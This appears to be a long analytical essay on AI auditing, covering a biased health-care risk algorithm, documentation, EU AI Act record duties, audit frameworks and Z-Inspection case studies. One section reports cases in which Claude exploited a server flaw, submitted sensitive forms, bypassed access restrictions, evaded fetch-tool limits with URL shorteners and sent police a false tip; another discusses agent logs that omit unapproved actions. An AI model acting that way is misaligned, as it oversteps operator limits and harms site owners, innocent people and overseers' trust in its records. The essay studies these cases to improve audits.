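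The target explained this, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons for the lower spending include poorer access to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

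They also trained new models that differed only in their target, and compared the patients each one ranked in the top 3%:

| Target | Share of top-ranked patients who were Black |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% |

Changing the target caused a fairly small loss of accuracy. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the model of chronic conditions. This was the largest performance gap the researchers found.

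Human review did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study covers one algorithm at one hospital, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also stresses. The size of the gap may therefore differ elsewhere. However, the choice of cost as the target was not unique to this developer. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

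### The record that would have exposed the choice

Cost was a defensible target because the programme aimed partly to save money, insurance claims record costs, and sicker patients tend to cost more. But these reasons come from the researchers, and an auditor would want a record of the developer's own reasons, dated before the model was trained.

People who use a system may not know what its target is. In a scenario that the playbook bases on this case, the head of the team using the algorithm can say only that it predicts "risk", so the person making the inquiry has to learn from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost. The playbook recommends a table that lists each algorithm's ideal target, its actual target and the danger of bias. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, the ideal target might be patients who choose not to come, while the actual target also includes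 those who have no way of getting there.

A fuller record for the health algorithm might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The score will predict the total cost of a patient's care over the next year |
| Who and when | Names of the product lead and the medical adviser; a date before training began |
| Ideal target | Health needs that extra care could meet |
| Reasons for choosing cost | The data is available; sicker patients usually cost more; the programme should save money |
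| Rejected alternatives | Avoidable cost; number of active chronic conditions. A reason for rejecting each |
| Who might lose | Patients who receive less care than they need. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients |
| Check before release | Whether Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill |
| Result and approval | The figures, the name of whoever accepted them, and a date for reconsidering the decision |

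The developer could have filled in the row about who might lose, because researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. The check would have needed only health records like those Obermeyer and colleagues used. A less candid team might have left the rejected alternatives blank, but the auditor would then have started by asking why.

The more common documents could all have been accurate without raising that question:

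| Document | What it would probably have shown | What it could have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The source and contents of the insurance claims | Whether cost is a good stand-in for need |
| Model card | Accurate predictions of cost for both groups | How ill patients with the same score were |
| List of inputs | No use of race | The disparity within the target |
| Version history | Later changes to the code | A choice made at the outset and never revisited |
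| Log of use | Patients' scores and who enrolled | Why the score predicted cost |

A careful author could have mentioned the problem under "caveats" in the model card, but none of the nine headings covers the other targets the team considered. The model card might have reassured an auditor, because it would have shown equal accuracy by race. A direct question is better, such as the one in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But a team that had always used cost might simply answer yes, while asking it to list alternative targets would make it think of some.

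Technical tests can help compare those alternatives, but someone has to supply them first. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a statistical method to a sample of 1,024 patients from the same case to find which of three given outcomes produces the least bias.

Whoever reads the record must also be able to recognise mistakes in it. The article on AI health literacy suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost, and that compliance staff may not have known how to check for it. If both groups had approved the record above, an auditor could have used it to find where the mistake occurred, but the record would not have prevented the mistake.

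### Tidied accounts

A complete file can still misrepresent how a team reached its decisions. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that auditors who use interviews and official documents usually arrive after the team has built the model. By then they may be unable to find out which alternatives the team considered before making a contested choice, or why it chose as it did. Wu draws on studies of scientific laboratories, which found that published reports tend to give "purified accounts" of scientists' decisions, presenting a series of sensible steps and leaving out how the scientists arrived at them.

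Developers may also record ethical concerns in technical terms. Wu observed a development team and found that its members discussed such concerns as problems of system performance. At the hospital, the only record of a worry about people who need interpreters might be a note that "ranking is weaker for patients with short records", which an auditor searching the files for "fairness" would miss.

Wu's criticism applies most strongly to final reports. Emails, code comments and abandoned versions can preserve what a final report leaves out, if the auditor is allowed to see them. Records written on the day of a decision are harder to tidy with hindsight. Some auditors also start early. Raji and colleagues designed their framework for use before launch, and Kim and colleagues recommend starting at the earliest stages.

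Such a record is still someone's account of events. A team that expects an audit may list a weak alternative only to reject it. The auditor can check whether anyone took the alternative seriously by looking for a trial run or a cost estimate. If the hospital says it considered predicting readmissions but never extracted the readmission data, it probably did not consider the option for long.

Wu also holds that every design decision is both technical and ethical. Even if that is right, no team can fully record every decision, so the people whose assumptions the auditor wants to examine will often choose what to record.

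### Missing, staged and secret records

Developers often keep no record of their design choices. Verma and colleagues report that developers, who may be working on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as slow and optional. Rules on what to document are also vaguer and less strictly enforced for AI than in fields such as health care. Raji and colleagues add that many AI teams work in fast, repeated cycles, which leave fewer records than older methods that build software from fixed requirements.

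Organisations can also produce documents mainly for the auditor. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". This can help, since a team that has to write down its reasons may notice that they are poor. But the records may also reflect the auditor's template more than the team's work. Records are suspicious if they cover ten decisions spread over two years but were all created in the same week, or if nobody in them ever disagrees. The auditor can compare the files' creation dates with the version history and ask to see the drafts. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and need to guard against audits becoming a way to manage its reputation.

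Suppliers may have good records but refuse to show them. The maker of COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, kept its formula and the weight of each factor secret, so outsiders could see little more than the questionnaire. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies because it was protected as a third party's intellectual property. Some companies have real secrets to protect, but Verma and colleagues warn that others may cite trade secrets to keep auditors away.

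A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract, as AstraZeneca's difficulty getting a partner's data suggests. Cobbe and colleagues recommend arrangements that let the buyer audit a supplier or compel it to provide information. The buyer does not need to demand the whole formula. To find the fault in the health algorithm, an auditor needed to know that it predicted cost, which the developer was willing to advertise.

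### Who wrote the record, and when there is no verdict

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose rules for what an auditor should report after finding a gap in the records. Agents are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails. The rules concern records of those actions, but an auditor can adapt them to records of design choices.

On their account, a claim is auditable only if someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves every external email" specifies none of these. In an invented example, they replace it with the claim that every email with an attachment that a firm's agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a particular policy. That policy required a person to approve the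 recipient and the attachment before the email was sent.

Three separate systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records what leaves the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log shows no approval. This email alone contradicts the claim about March. For another email, no record of approval survives, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data. The verdict on this email is "undecidable" because the lost log could have contained an approval. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

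To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every relevant email and that each one complied. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never be enough. Suppose the log lists emails *a* and *b*, both approved. In one history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent *c* without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

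Digital signatures do not solve this problem, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries. A tamper-protected log kept by the software running the agent revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

Suppose the hospital claims that it always considers alternatives. An auditor could check a more specific claim: "Under version 2 of the design policy, the quality committee compared at least two targets for every patient-ranking tool before the hospital began using it in 2026." The committee's secretary writes the minutes, and the IT department keeps a separate list of installed tools, so the committee cannot hide a tool by leaving it out of the minutes. If complete minutes show that the committee approved a tool after discussing only one target, they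 contradict the claim. If the minutes for March are lost and no other record shows a breach, the claim is undecidable. Auditors need the same caution with the lowest rating on the hospital's fairness scale, "There is no comparison", because failing to find a comparison does not establish that nobody made one.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on real audits. The method also cannot establish what the person who approved an email understood, or settle claims that depend on meaning, such as whether an agent "discloses no identifying information". Many claims about design are similarly hard to settle. Minutes can prove that a committee discussed two targets, but they are much weaker evidence that it considered both fairly.

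### Documentation duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 18 requires providers to keep it. An annex to the Act requires the documentation to include the key design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise. A developer that used cost to find patients in need would therefore have to record that target, although the annex does not expressly require a record of the options the developer rejected.

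Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" in logs throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A provider might therefore comply by keeping a log that its own system writes, and an auditor would still need a second source to find out what the log omits.

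These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and education. For AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

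## What a preset framework can leave out

EU legislators decided which records high-risk AI systems need before most of those systems existed. Similarly, ethics auditors usually work from a preset framework, a list of values or criteria fixed before they gather any evidence. Wu argues that such a list can hide risks its writers did not think of.

### Wu's argument, premise by premise

Wu makes the argument in a few sentences about the AstraZeneca audit. It has three premises and a conclusion:

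1. The auditor starts from values that somebody has already chosen.
2. Those values govern what the auditor records.
3. Some ethically relevant facts fit none of the chosen values.
4. The auditor therefore leaves those facts out and misses new ethical risks.

Wu says only that a preset framework "may lead" to such omissions, which is easy to accept because any method may miss something. Anyone who commissions an audit also needs to know how often they occur and whether the framework causes them.

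Auditors start from chosen values almost by definition, because without criteria they could describe an organisation but not judge it. Wu also says that presets treat the same values as relevant to every system. This is a fair criticism of a fairness metric that testers apply to every model, but it fits AstraZeneca less well. The company had written its own principles, and the auditors discussed with its staff what those principles meant for particular projects.

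The values only partly determine what the auditor records. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions and followed up on the answers, and auditors who use the Impact-AI method create inductive codes for whatever their criteria do not cover. Suppose a nurse at the hypothetical hospital, interviewed about fairness, mentions that patients have learned that a computer decides whom she calls. She adds that some patients now think a call means they are dying, and a few have stopped answering. The auditor would surely write this down, even though no fairness criterion covers patients' fear.

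The chosen values still govern where the auditor looks and what counts towards the verdict. They influence whom the auditor interviews and which documents the auditor requests, before there is any answer to follow up. An auditor who is checking only whether the ranking is fair might talk to the data scientists and the quality committee and never meet this nurse. A fact can also reach the auditor's notes without affecting the result. If every rating belongs to a fairness criterion, the hospital can still score a 5, and the report may mention the frightened patients only in an appendix or not at all.

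The premise that some ethically relevant facts fit none of the values is the hardest to support, and Wu's own case study offers little evidence for it. From October to December 2023, Wu observed the AI lab of a foundation that trains diplomats, while working there as a paid intern. The lab was building a chatbot to answer questions about international conferences. Its manager worried that the software would retrieve passages without their context. If a transcript quoted Donald Trump on a border wall, for example, the chatbot might present his personal opinion as the official position of the United States, or the reverse, because it lacked information about whether he was president at the time.

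The manager called this a performance problem. Wu recognised it as an ethical one, using a category from an existing map of the ethics of algorithms, "inconclusive evidence", which includes seeing connections that are not there. The difficulty was that nobody in the lab used this existing name for the risk. Wu also suggests that observing developers might "even add new principles", but none of the case study's three episodes produces one.

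### Missing values and missing criteria

The hospital's framework could have left out the patients' fear in two ways. If the hospital promised only to be fair, the framework lacks a relevant value, because fear of a phone call has little to do with fairness. If the hospital also promised to avoid harm, the framework includes a suitable value but has no criterion that requires anyone to find out how patients react to the calls.

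What the auditor can say depends on whether the framework lacks a criterion or a whole value. When only a criterion is missing, the hospital may be breaking a promise it has already made, and any high rating it received for avoiding harm was misleading. The auditor can propose a new criterion under the same promise. When a value is missing, the hospital can reply that it never promised to uphold it. Its fairness rating remains correct for what it covers, and its board would have to decide whether to commit to the missing value.

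Even if a framework's values cover every risk, they may not help an auditor notice one. A phrase such as "avoid harm" covers almost anything that people later regard as wrong, so it is easy to fit a risk to that value once somebody has noticed the risk. Before then, an auditor told only to look for harm would have thousands of possibilities to consider.

In practice, people have read "harm" quite narrowly. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 60 included non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm, and some called for AI never to cause harm, even unintentionally. But harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, and only a few documents mentioned psychological or emotional effects. An auditor who relied on these documents would have had a principle that covered the frightened patients, but probably would not have asked about them.

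An auditor can ask whether people could explain a problem using the framework's listed values without stretching their meaning. If not, the framework is missing a value. If the listed values do cover the problem, but a competent auditor working from the list beforehand would not have looked for evidence of it, the framework is missing a criterion.

Jobin and colleagues' list is a good one for trying this out because it draws on so many documents and dates from 2019. Its 11 principles are transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity.

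### Environmental cost

AI systems need a lot of computing power and therefore electricity, but many audit tools don't cover this. Züger and colleagues cite a survey of auditing tools that covered fairness, explainability and privacy but no environmental aspects.

Sustainability was already one of the 11 principles in 2019, and some of the documents asked for AI to use energy more efficiently and have a smaller ecological footprint. But it appeared in only 14 of the 84 documents. Although the combined list covers environmental impact, most of the individual lists would have omitted it or left it to a broader principle. An organisation that adopted only the five most common principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) would have no obvious place to record its electricity use. AstraZeneca's five principles don't mention the environment either, although an auditor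 could interpret "socially beneficial" broadly enough to include it.

A preset framework can include environmental criteria. The Impact-AI method has a group of criteria for environmental sustainability, and Züger and colleagues mention a separate set of 19 criteria that covers social, environmental and economic sustainability.

The law is part of the explanation. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act does not require providers of high-risk systems to monitor the environmental impact of development. Article 95 makes such work voluntary, and Article 112 leaves open the possibility of adding requirements later. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) criticises the Act's treatment of inference, meaning the use of a model after training, as a loophole in its environmental transparency, because inference often accounts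 for a significant portion of a system's energy use. That article dates from January, before the Digital Omnibus amended the Act.

An auditor who asks people what they care about, instead of starting from a list, might still leave out the environment. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia weighed Jobin and colleagues' 11 principles when choosing between AI systems for medicine, finance or education. Overall, participants favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, and gave low priority to sustainability and solidarity. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

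People choosing a product for themselves may answer differently than they would if an auditor asked whom the system could harm. Still, the result suggests an advantage of presets, since they can include the interests of people users rarely think about, such as those living near a data centre. The experiment also gives Wu some support. Preferences differed between countries and between uses, which is a reason to be wary of using one list for every audit.

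Environmental harm is therefore more a neglected risk than an emerging one. It shows that frameworks often omit something important, but it is weak evidence that auditors need a method for finding risks nobody has identified, since it was already in some of the documents by 2019.

### Agents acting on real websites

AI agents are a better test, because few people in 2019 were writing criteria for systems that browse the web and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude, the company's AI model, did on real websites during testing and internal use, including sites belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a version of Claude sent a local police department a tip about a homicide.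 "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, leaving the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic sorted the actions into four categories and judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact in the real world. Most of them fit the principles from 2019:

| What Claude did | Closest of the 11 principles | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Non-maleficence, which includes security | Well |
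| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | Non-maleficence and responsibility | Well |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Non-maleficence; privacy if the data was personal | Fairly well |
| Used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages | None clearly | Poorly |

A false tip could lead detectives to an innocent person, so the principle of avoiding harm plainly applies. The shortened web addresses are harder to classify. They may have harmed nobody, and the concern is that Claude got around a limit its operators relied on. None of the 11 principles requires an AI system to stay within such limits. Jobin and colleagues list "non-subversion" under non-maleficence, and an auditor could interpret that term broadly enough to cover this case. One could also argue that limits matter only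 because they prevent harm and help people answer for what a system does, so no new value is necessary. Of the two cases, this one comes closer to showing a value that the principles lack. AstraZeneca's shorter list would have worked better here, because the company had promised human oversight of its systems.

The missing criteria are easier to see. An auditor in 2019 might well have checked whether a person reviews a system's output before anyone acts on it. This makes sense for a tool that ranks patients, but an agent that submits a form has already acted by the time anyone reads the output. A criterion for agents could be: "Before an agent gets access to live websites, the team lists the kinds of form it may submit. Software outside the agent records every submission. A named person checks the record each day and informs the owner of any site that the agent has affected." This criterion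 follows from principles that were common in 2019, but the person writing it has to know that AI systems now fill in forms by themselves.

Even with a good list of values, an audit can miss some risks because of the evidence the auditor collects. An auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers would not find the false tip if the managers had not heard about it. The auditor could find it only in records of what the agent did.

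### Whether the list is to blame

Auditors' practice seems at first to confirm Wu's argument. The auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed in 2022 focused on bias, privacy and explainability, neglected other principles and rarely consulted the public.

The researchers link this narrow focus to regulation. Existing or expected laws were a main reason clients hired auditors, and also affected what clients wanted them to test. This evidence comes from auditors, who may not know all their clients' reasons.

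Schiff and colleagues found that audits were narrow, but they did not establish that preset frameworks were the cause. They did not compare auditors who used a fixed list with auditors who did not, or look for risks that the audits had missed. Many of the auditors had also created their own frameworks and adapted their work to each client. If auditors who can choose their own framework still concentrate on the same few topics, presets probably do not fully explain the narrowness.

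Another likely reason is that some topics are easier to test. Software can calculate a difference in selection rates, but there is no comparable test for a loss of dignity. One American auditor worried that promoting technical tools created a "false illusion that we can engineer our way out of these problems".

A defender of Wu could fairly reply that a law is also a preset framework, written by legislators instead of auditors. But encouraging auditors to keep an open mind will achieve little if their clients pay only for the bias test that a law requires. Someone would have to change the law or persuade clients to pay for more than the required test.

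The interview sample is also limited. Thirty-four of the 100 people invited took part, and 15 of the 23 organisations were based mainly in the United States or Spain. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they contain little about the systems that many auditors now examine.

Tools for making AI trustworthy show a similar concentration. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 938 tools that the OECD had listed in its catalogue by 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, and very few tools dealt with environmental impact. The catalogue's procedural tools, such as checklists and template policies, are the closest to a qualitative audit, and they most often addressed transparency, fairness and privacy.

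Explainability rarely appeared in the catalogue, although it was one of the main topics in the 2022 interviews. This may be partly because labels differ. The OECD lists explainability separately from transparency, while Jobin and colleagues treat it as part of transparency.

The catalogue shows which tools people have built, not which ones auditors use. It also gives a small example of Wu's concern. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's own labels, which come from a fixed list of aims. A tool for a risk outside that list would have had to go under another label, so their count could not reveal that risk.

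### Why auditors fix a list in advance

Auditors still have good reasons to use presets. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe a list of risks that the auditing company Eticas developed through its work on more than 50 AI systems in 12 sectors. They work with the company and declare its commercial interest, but readers can judge most of their reasons for using presets independently. The list has 10 categories and 70 subcategories. For instance, one subcategory under bias and fairness covers systematically worse outcomes for protected groups.

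A shared list makes audits easier to compare. If two firms audit two hiring tools and both report on worse outcomes for protected groups, a buyer can read the results side by side. If each firm had let its conversations determine what to examine, one report might be about older applicants and the other about stress among recruiters. Galdon Clavell and colleagues promise comparability only between concepts, since two auditors can examine the same risk with different tests.

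A preset framework also limits the work, so the client can estimate the cost and the auditor knows when the audit is finished. A search for anything that might be wrong has no obvious end, and one public inventory contains over 1,700 risks, far too many for an audit that lasts a few weeks. A comprehensive audit typically covers 10 to 30 subcategories. Each is a risk that an auditor can assess with a single method, so the company splits any risk that needs two methods and merges risks that auditors would always test together.

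Readers can also trace findings to legal duties, because Eticas has matched its categories to 18 outside frameworks. For example, someone who reads a finding about bias can look up Article 10 of the AI Act, which concerns bias in the data for high-risk systems. But of the seven frameworks that are laws or standards organisations may have to comply with, none matches the company's category for environmental impact, and only one closely matches its category for AI agents. An auditor who included only risks with a clear legal duty would therefore probably omit both.

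Fixing the standard beforehand also makes an unwelcome result harder to dispute. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published tests of how often a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 revealed email addresses from the text it had received. It revealed none when the testers gave no examples of such disclosure, but revealed some in 51% of trials after one example and 84% after three. Under the company's rule, the worst result decides the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest. A developer who had seen the figures before the rule was set might have argued for using the average, which is 45%.

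The same reasoning applies to interviews and documents. If an auditor adds a criterion about frightened patients halfway through an audit, the hospital can object that nobody told it about the criterion. The auditor can still report what the nurse said, but it is fairer to keep that separate from the ratings and add the criterion to the next audit.

This protection works best if the audited organisation and readers can see the standard. Eticas publishes the thresholds for the email example but keeps most others private, which makes them hard for outsiders to challenge or defend. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the published thresholds a first attempt that they expect to refine.

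A list that stays fixed during one audit can change before the next, which answers part of Wu's objection. Early lists of AI risks did not include the environment, but Eticas now has a category for it. The company also added AI agents as a provisional category, later made it an established one, and has retired 25 subcategories. But a listed risk may still lack a way to check it. Eticas's assessment method covers five of the ten categories, excluding the environment and agents, although the company has done some pilot work on agents.

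Galdon Clavell and colleagues also acknowledge that their list is "a residue of practice". It is most detailed for the sectors where Eticas has worked most often, so it is more likely to omit risks in industries the company has rarely audited. To look for omissions, they compared it with a list of 12 risks from generative AI published by NIST, the American standards institute. Their own list covered seven of the risks directly and four partly, but had no category for intellectual property. They reported the gap instead of stretching another category to cover it, which is also more honest when an auditor's values do not quite fit a new problem. However, the comparison could not reveal risks missing from both lists.

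## Methods for finding risks the framework does not name

To find a risk that no list includes, someone has to study the system itself, the people who build it or the people it affects. The methods below differ in who does this and when.

| Method | Who looks | When | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Inspection | Experts from several fields, together with the system's owners | During design or after launch | Scenarios of how people use the system |
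| Ethnographic audit trail | A researcher working inside the development team | While the team builds the system | Meetings, code, conversations and everyday decisions |
| Consultation | People who use the system or whom it affects | At any time | Their own experience and fears |

### How Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection is a process for assessing whether people can trust an AI system. An international group of researchers began work on it in late 2018, and *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. The process uses a fixed list from ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up. The guidelines contain four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven more specific requirements, such as transparency and accountability, each with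 sub-requirements.

In the set-up phase, the organisers recruit experts in fields such as philosophy, law, medicine and computer science, check them for conflicts of interest, and agree on what the assessment will cover.

The assessment phase has four tasks. The team first writes scenarios that describe who deals with the system, what each person expects from it and what happens step by step. The experts use these scenarios to identify problems, which they describe in their own words before mapping each one to a principle, requirement and sub-requirement on the fixed list. Finally, they check the developers' claims against evidence, and may go back to revise the earlier steps. In the last phase, the team makes recommendations and may arrange for someone to monitor the system.

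This order partly answers Wu's objection to preset frameworks. An expert can describe a problem before deciding which heading it belongs under, so a problem with no obvious heading at least gets written down. But the steps overlapped when the method's developers applied it to emergency calls in Copenhagen. The experts already had the requirements in mind as they went through the scenarios, and several of their first findings appear under headings taken from the list.

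### Software that listens to emergency calls

Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. A dispatcher who recognises one can tell the caller how to resuscitate the patient, whose chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute of delay. Since autumn 2020, the centre has used software that transcribes each call and alerts the dispatcher if the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest.

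About 30 people took part in the assessment. In their scenario, a bystander calls about a patient in cardiac arrest and describes what has happened. The software then shows an alert, which the dispatcher can act on or ignore.

Working through this scenario revealed a conflict between human control and preventing harm, both of which ethical frameworks usually recommend. In a study of 108,607 recorded calls, the software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers, and it missed fewer of them. If dispatchers may ignore its alerts, some patients could die who would have survived had the dispatcher acted on the alert. But only about 21% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers' own judgements, so requiring dispatchers to follow every alert would send many ambulances to people who did not need them.

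The experts split into four working groups, which recorded problems separately so that no single view would dominate. They then merged their lists into ten issues. Four of them show how well the mapping worked:

| Issue | Where the team put it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The software may work less well for callers with accents or other languages | Fairness: avoidance of unfair bias | Well |
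| Dispatchers cannot see why the software raised an alert | Transparency: explainability | Well |
| It is unclear whether patients in the trial should have had a say in it | "Fundamental rights", which is not one of the seven requirements | Fairly well |
| It is unclear whether the system adds any value | Societal and environmental well-being: impact on society or democracy | Poorly |

The last issue may be the most important. In a randomised trial of 5,242 calls, the software's alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests. Few readers would look under "society or democracy" to learn whether a medical tool helps anyone. "Accuracy" would not be a much better heading, because the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet its alerts made no clear difference to their recognition. The seven requirements mostly concern how a system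 should behave, and an auditor could work through them without asking whether anyone needs the system.

Zicari and colleagues say that mapping problems to a fixed list was surprisingly difficult and lost some ethical nuance, though they do not describe this as a misfit. They accepted the loss because the experts found so many problems that, without the list to give them a stopping point, they would have "discussed interminably".

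The assessment had other weaknesses. Zicari and colleagues call it a self-assessment by independent experts and the project's owner, and two of the paper's authors worked for the emergency service. The team had no contact with the company that built the software and could not see how it worked. It had not yet checked the claims, which was its fourth task. The fixed list includes environmental well-being, but the team could not make a recommendation on it because it had no figures for the energy used in training.

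*Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Mökander, Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of the method's use in environmental monitoring as well as health care. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) credits Z-Inspection with improving systems and increasing trust in them, but the research it cites for this comes from the group that developed the method. The Copenhagen study did not compare the team's findings with those of an auditor who used only the guidelines, so it is hard to tell how many of the ten issues depended on the open discussion.

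### When a problem does not fit the list

A later case shows more clearly what mapping can hide. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) applied Z-Inspection to a South Korean prototype that shows doctors which genes contribute most to a patient's estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. Unlike the Copenhagen team, they worked while the designers could still change the tool. One group covered ethics, law and human rights, another covered medicine, and a third covered technology.

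The ethics group left one issue unmapped because it decided that the issue went beyond the European guidelines. The group wanted the designers to consider the wider debate about the social effects of genetic testing. Leaving this unmapped was more honest than forcing it under one of the guidelines' headings, but an auditor cannot check an issue this broad. Someone would first have to name a particular effect, such as relatives learning about their own risk from a patient's result.

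The group mapped the right not to know, meaning a person's right not to learn about their own genetic risk, to both privacy and transparency. Transparency, whose sub-requirements are explainability and communication, is an odd fit because a clinic could explain every result perfectly and still violate the right by telling someone who did not want to hear. An auditor who saw only the heading "transparency" might even give the clinic credit for this. A better criterion would be that, before the test, the clinic asks each patient whether they want to learn the result, records the answer and follows it. This criterion is much easier to derive from the experts' own description than from the heading.

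The diabetes case also offers evidence for preset lists. The ethics group tried HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because time and expertise were short, the group used AI to draft sample answers to some of the method's questions, then reviewed them. Many drafts were too general, but the exercise raised considerations that had not come up in the earlier discussions. Beuthan and colleagues conclude that a thorough assessment needs both the structure and the experts' judgement. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the questions and how much from the AI that answered them. Still, an open discussion can evidently miss things too. It seems sensible to hold the discussion first and consult the list afterwards, so that the list can add topics without narrowing the conversation.

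### Watching a team build its system

Both Z-Inspection teams relied heavily on what a system's owners told them. Wu wanted to see developers make decisions, so she or he used ethnography, in which a researcher spends time with a group and records what its members do and say. At the diplomacy foundation, Wu joined the AI lab's meetings, visited its office in Belgrade twice, interviewed staff and examined parts of the code. The lab's chatbot was part of a larger conference-reporting system that also transcribed and summarised recordings of the sessions.

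The first of three episodes Wu describes is the origin of the project. The foundation's director had written a master's thesis in 1992 on using AI to assign legal responsibility for environmental accidents, and later argued that software could take over routine parts of a diplomat's work. He therefore asked the lab for a chain of connected tools instead of a single program for summaries. The lab could automate only activities it could describe as a series of steps. A human reporter might email a speaker to clarify a remark, but the system had no such step.

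In the second episode, the lab had to decide what makes a good summary. A linguist taught the developers to divide a conversation into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide answers into main points and supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same annual event for years, mainly wanted to know what was new. Her request was reasonable, but a newcomer might need the background she wanted to leave out. An auditor who later read that the system produces "useful" summaries would have to ask which readers they were supposed to be useful to.

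In the third episode, the manager worried about passages losing their context, which was an ethical problem as well as a technical one. The chatbot's software split the transcripts into short passages and gave each a position in a mathematical space, so that passages with similar meanings lay close together. When a user asked a question, the system retrieved the nearest passages and gave them to a language model, which wrote the answer without seeing the rest of the transcript.

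Suppose a delegate explains that she is speaking for a group of scientists and says two paragraphs later, "We cannot accept this text." A user asks a chatbot about her country's position. The chatbot retrieves the refusal without the explanation and reports that her government rejected the text.

A developer would see this as a retrieval error that better retrieval would fix. But the foundation supports small and developing states, and a diplomat who could not attend every session might pass the answer on to a minister. The delegate would then appear to have committed her government to a position it never stated, and neither the diplomat nor the minister could easily notice the mistake. In a performance score, this would count as one wrong answer, the same as a misspelt name, whereas an ethical assessment would also cover who relies on the answer and who could correct it.

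The lab had added a button that shows the passages behind each answer. Wu believes that this lets users judge an answer's accuracy and reduces the potential harm. The button should help when the language model invents something or misreads a passage. It helps less when the passage itself lacks context, because the user sees that same passage. An auditor could write a more demanding criterion: "For every answer about a country's position, the user can see who was speaking, in what role and on what date, together with the surrounding text." The lab began new experiments on the problem in December 2023, and they were still under way when Wu wrote the study.

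### The ethnographic audit trail

Software teams often keep an audit trail, a chronological record of the steps they took to build a system. Meta, for example, published a log of how it trained its language model OPT. Such records mostly cover changes to code and data. Wu proposes that a social scientist or ethicist working inside the lab keep a second record, the ethnographic audit trail, showing who wanted each important change, what else the team considered and what influenced the outcome.

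Wu expects three benefits. A later auditor would have evidence that does not depend on tidied records. People might find new risks in the trail, and so reinterpret ethical principles or add new ones. Developers might discuss ethics more often if the ethnographer took part in their meetings and regularly reported back to them.

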